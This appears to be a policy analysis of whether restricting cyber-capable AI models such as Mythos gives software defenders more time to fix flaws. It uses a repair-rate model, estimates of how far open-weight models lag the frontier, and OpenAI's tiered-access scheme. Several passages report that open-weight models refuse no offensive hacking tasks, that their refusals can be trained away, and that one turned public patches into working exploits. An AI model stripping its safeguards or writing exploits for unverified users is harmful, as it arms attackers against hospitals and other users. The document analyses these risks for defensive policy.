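A long pause would also hurt defenders. The NSA recommends P-384 and RSA as stopgaps, and defenders need to know whether an improved attack would defeat those too. Anthropic and OpenAI defended continued testing in their statement, saying that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short pause while the companies improve their security is reasonable. If the pause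 continues, cryptographers outside the NSA and the companies should at least check the stopgaps confidentially.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders do not have the dates needed to work out how long the NSA knew of the weaknesses before it warned the public. The companies gave their first private warnings in the summer, between ten weeks and five and a half months before 2 December, but they may have described only general progress then and disclosed the actual weaknesses later. Officials needed some of that time to check the findings and prepare advice. They have not said whether the NSA's codebreakers also used the time to attack foreign traffic.

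The VEP may not have required a review of such use. Soghoian thinks the process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It fits them badly in any case, because it relies on the government privately telling a product's maker about a flaw, and P-256 is in thousands of products. The government briefed at least Cloudflare before the details were public, but has not published a list of the companies it told or explained how it chose them.

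Soghoian's larger question is whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. He argues that if it found them years ago and kept them secret, it could have spared the world a rushed and expensive replacement by disclosing them. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA did know, by 2015, of a computationally demanding attack on 256-bit curves that would not work on larger ones. That year the agency removed P-256 from its approved list, kept the larger P-384, readmitted RSA, and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so.

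The NSA's stated reason in 2015 was progress in quantum computing. That explains why suppliers should wait for post-quantum methods. It explains the preference for P-384 less well, because a quantum computer able to break P-256 would not need to be vastly larger to break P-384. The agency may have wanted a bigger safety margin for top-secret data. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts against Wang's theory, unless the NSA had kept the earlier work from the British too. The theory is still speculation, and Wang largely presents it that way.

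Outsiders can test part of Wang's explanation if the companies publish their method. If the attack gets steadily harder as the curves get larger, the 2015 list could have been ordinary caution. If the attack works at 256 bits but fails completely at 384, Wang's explanation becomes much more likely.

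## Whether restricted access gives defenders more time

The main public argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that it gives the people who maintain software some months to find and repair flaws with the model before attackers can use it. This head start will end because other developers are building similar models. Restriction therefore makes people safer only if defenders repair more flaws before attackers catch up than they would have with wider access.

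### Time and speed

Suppose attackers get an equally capable model after T months, and until then defenders repair the remaining flaws at a constant rate r per month. The share they repair in that time is

1 − e^(−rT).

Suppose, for illustration, that many vetted defenders have the model, they repair roughly 10% of the remaining flaws each month (r = 0.10), and attackers catch up after six months. Defenders then repair about 45% of the flaws in that time. If restriction holds attackers off for nine months but halves r to 0.05, because fewer people are searching and repairing, defenders repair only about 36%, despite having three more months.

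The result depends only on the repair rate, r, multiplied by the length of the head start, T. Broad access gives 0.10 × 6 = 0.6, and restricted access matches that over nine months if the repair rate is about 0.067. A restriction that lengthens the head start by half therefore breaks even if it slows repairs by a third.

The example treats all flaws as equally serious, although a flaw in Windows endangers far more people than one in an obscure program. It also assumes that vetted defenders don't leak or misuse the model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards, attackers would have had it on the first day, T would have been zero, and almost any restriction would have done better. The dispute is over whether to give access to a few hundred organisations at most or to many thousands of vetted defenders.

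### How soon attackers catch up

Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can work, because attackers can download them and run them unobserved. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 was then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index.

Government testers found a similar or shorter lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the first comparison more because it tested many more short tasks than networks. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability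 as similar to Opus 4.6's. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it appears to be shrinking.

AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have ended between early August and early November. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warns that its own results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that advance. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind that trend, they will not match Mythos Preview until about the middle of 2027. They could match it much sooner through distillation.

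Keeping Mythos from a hospital does not slow Z.ai down. If an equal model becomes free to download after 6.5 months, restriction can't give defenders the nine months assumed in the example. At half speed, they would then repair only 28% of the flaws. They would need a repair rate of 0.092 to break even, so the restriction could slow repairs by no more than about 8% before it did more harm than good.

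Open-weight models also present few obstacles to attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's limits. These models are cheap to run, too. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models.

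Even a few months can be useful to a company that repairs flaws quickly, so Risky Business goes too far in arguing that these advances make the debate about Mythos moot. Open-weight developers can also add a little time. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work. But anyone who has the weights can usually train away the model's refusals.

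For some flaws, attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos, because the fix shows them where to look. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim had to click only once. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). That precaution protects users less if a cheap model can work from the code alone. Delivering updates faster reduces this danger, which restricting Mythos does not address.

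### How fast defenders repair

The best public evidence on repair is Anthropic's count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Anthropic said the projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by late May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 known fixes for flaws of every severity in early September, and Anthropic counted 629 on 2 November. The increase between September and November is about 100 fixes a month, which is 5% of the roughly 2,100 reports listed as awaiting a fix in September but only 2% of the 4,458 unfixed reports in November.

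Both figures are well below the 10% in the example. At 5% per month, defenders would repair 26% of the flaws in six months, and at 2% they would repair 11%, so most would still be open when attackers caught up. The danger is smaller than the number of open flaws suggests, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. That is only 15 more than in September, while the number of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every fix that Anthropic knows a project has released, even if the project never answered the report. The higher figure is the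 better measure of repair. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement.

VulnCheck's point about delay is stronger. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. The firm attributes them to other people finding flaws that were still in Anthropic's queue. Some may instead be flaws that Claude found twice. But Garrity had already identified 18 flaws that projects fixed before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could find a flaw in the queue as easily as another researcher could.

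Too few people are available to check and repair flaws, and many of them are volunteers. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. In October it introduced a scanner that lets projects request results and check them themselves. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by then the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

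Some of that checking was wasted effort. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Claude also overstates severity. It rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of them. According to Cornelißen, curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it gets so many. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as curl's developers do.

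Companies fix their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic reported in May that Microsoft expected the number of new patches it releases to "continue trending larger for some time".

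Wider access therefore speeds up repair mainly where the user owns the code and has staff to fix it. It helps much less where three volunteers have to read every report, and more people searching may even slow them down by sending duplicates. The example's assumption that restriction halves the repair rate probably overstates the slowdown for open-source software and could understate it for companies with their own code and engineers.

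Defenders can also raise the repair rate without changing who may use the model. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, calls for sustained investment in shared software. In the example, doubling the repair rate has the same effect as doubling the time, and a rival developer can't undo it by publishing a new model.

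### Defenders without access

On 14 June, two days after the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, security executives and researchers asked the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos organised their open letter, which PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* says was addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the supporters. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatures.

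The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because other leading models had the same weakness that Amazon's researchers had reported in Fable 5. Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

Some of the signatories' companies sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in access as well as relevant experience. Their argument is stronger against an order that cut off defenders along with everyone else than against a limited release that gives defenders the model first. The order also lasted only 18 days. Even if all repairs had stopped for that long, defenders would have missed fixing about 6% of the remaining flaws at the example's faster rate. The greater harm is probably that security teams hesitate to rely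 on a model they could suddenly lose. American companies have since released more models for defensive research, so Stamos's precedent has not held so far.

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) points out that hospitals, towns and small firms will get better-patched software from Microsoft and Google, but not the ability to find flaws themselves. A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's access as soon as it installs the fixes, but Microsoft won't check the hospital's old scanners or the booking system a local contractor wrote.

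However, giving the hospital its own access might not help much. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate such a model. It proposes reaching them through security contractors, large software suppliers and CISA-supported programmes. On that view, the hospital's contractor needs access more than the hospital does.

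Large companies and government laboratories in allied countries do have the staff, so they lose more when they are excluded. A British bank gets the same Windows fixes as an American one, but without access it can't use the model on its own payment software. The loss is greatest for programs used mainly in one of those countries, because no American partner is likely to search them for flaws.

### OpenAI's case for wider access

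A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a broader approach, expanding the company's vetting programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. OpenAI wanted to admit people by objective criteria such as identity checks, and objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In its action plan later that month, the company argued that attackers would not wait and that defenders had to adopt the technology faster than their adversaries.

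The programme gives different users different versions of a model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system has the vulnerable version. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but won't attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stricter checks, will also run the exploit against a live system that the user has permission to test.

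This gives many people useful tools while limiting the harm from any one leaked account. With thousands of users, some leaks are almost certain, but most of the leaked accounts would not have the most permissive version. Identity checks are still a weak test of intentions, because a criminal can have a real name and a job in security.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to criticise a rival's narrow release, and its own model was less dangerous to share. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered to its most trusted users in April, was a version of an existing model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI became more cautious when it had a stronger model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, and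 includes plans to widen access to trusted defenders.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised use of its models, training and technical help for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Training and technical help could raise the repair rate at a small utility more than access to the models alone would.

### Releasing a model in stages

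A staged release begins with a few organisations and adds more on a schedule. The first stage should go to those that maintain the most widely used software, because one repair by Apple or the Linux developers protects millions of people who will never use the model. Later stages can include operators of critical infrastructure, then other vetted defenders. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* described Anthropic's limited release as, in many respects, the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged.

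Anthropic had moved some way in this direction by August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes giving more people the model's results without giving them the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. The company also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software.

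This is a sensible compromise, though attackers can also use a list of flaws. A dishonest customer could upload someone else's open-source code as their own, so Anthropic still has to check who its customers are and what they scan.

The table adds a staged release to the earlier example. Access is narrow for two months and then broad, and attackers catch up after eight months. All the rates and periods are illustrative except the 6.5 months, which comes from Epoch AI's estimate.

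| Policy | Months until attackers catch up | Repair rate per month | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access for vetted defenders | 6 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Narrow access | 9 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Narrow access at the break-even rate | 9 | 0.067 | 45% |
| Narrow access, with open-weight models catching up sooner | 6.5 | 0.05 | 28% |
| Staged access | 8 | 0.05 for two months, then 0.10 | 50% |

Staging does best here because it slows repairs only briefly. In a two-month first stage at half speed, defenders lose one month of full-speed repairs, so they gain time overall if the stage delays attackers by more than one month. It would not delay attackers that long if open-weight models caught up after 6.5 months regardless. Even then, the first stage could be worthwhile if its members repaired the most dangerous flaws.

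Narrow access makes most sense when a new model is far ahead of anything attackers can download, its safeguards are unproven, and a few companies own most of the software at risk. Those conditions largely held for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Broad access makes more sense when open-weight models are close behind, developers can vet users well, and many organisations have code that only they can check and staff ready to fix it. By November, the case for keeping Mythos Preview from vetted defenders had become weak, although newer models such as Mythos 5.2 could justify a short initial period of narrow access.

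A developer could make a period of restricted access more useful by announcing the end date along with the model. Defenders without access could then hire staff and arrange contractors in advance, and a government that wanted an extension would have to explain which repairs needed more time.
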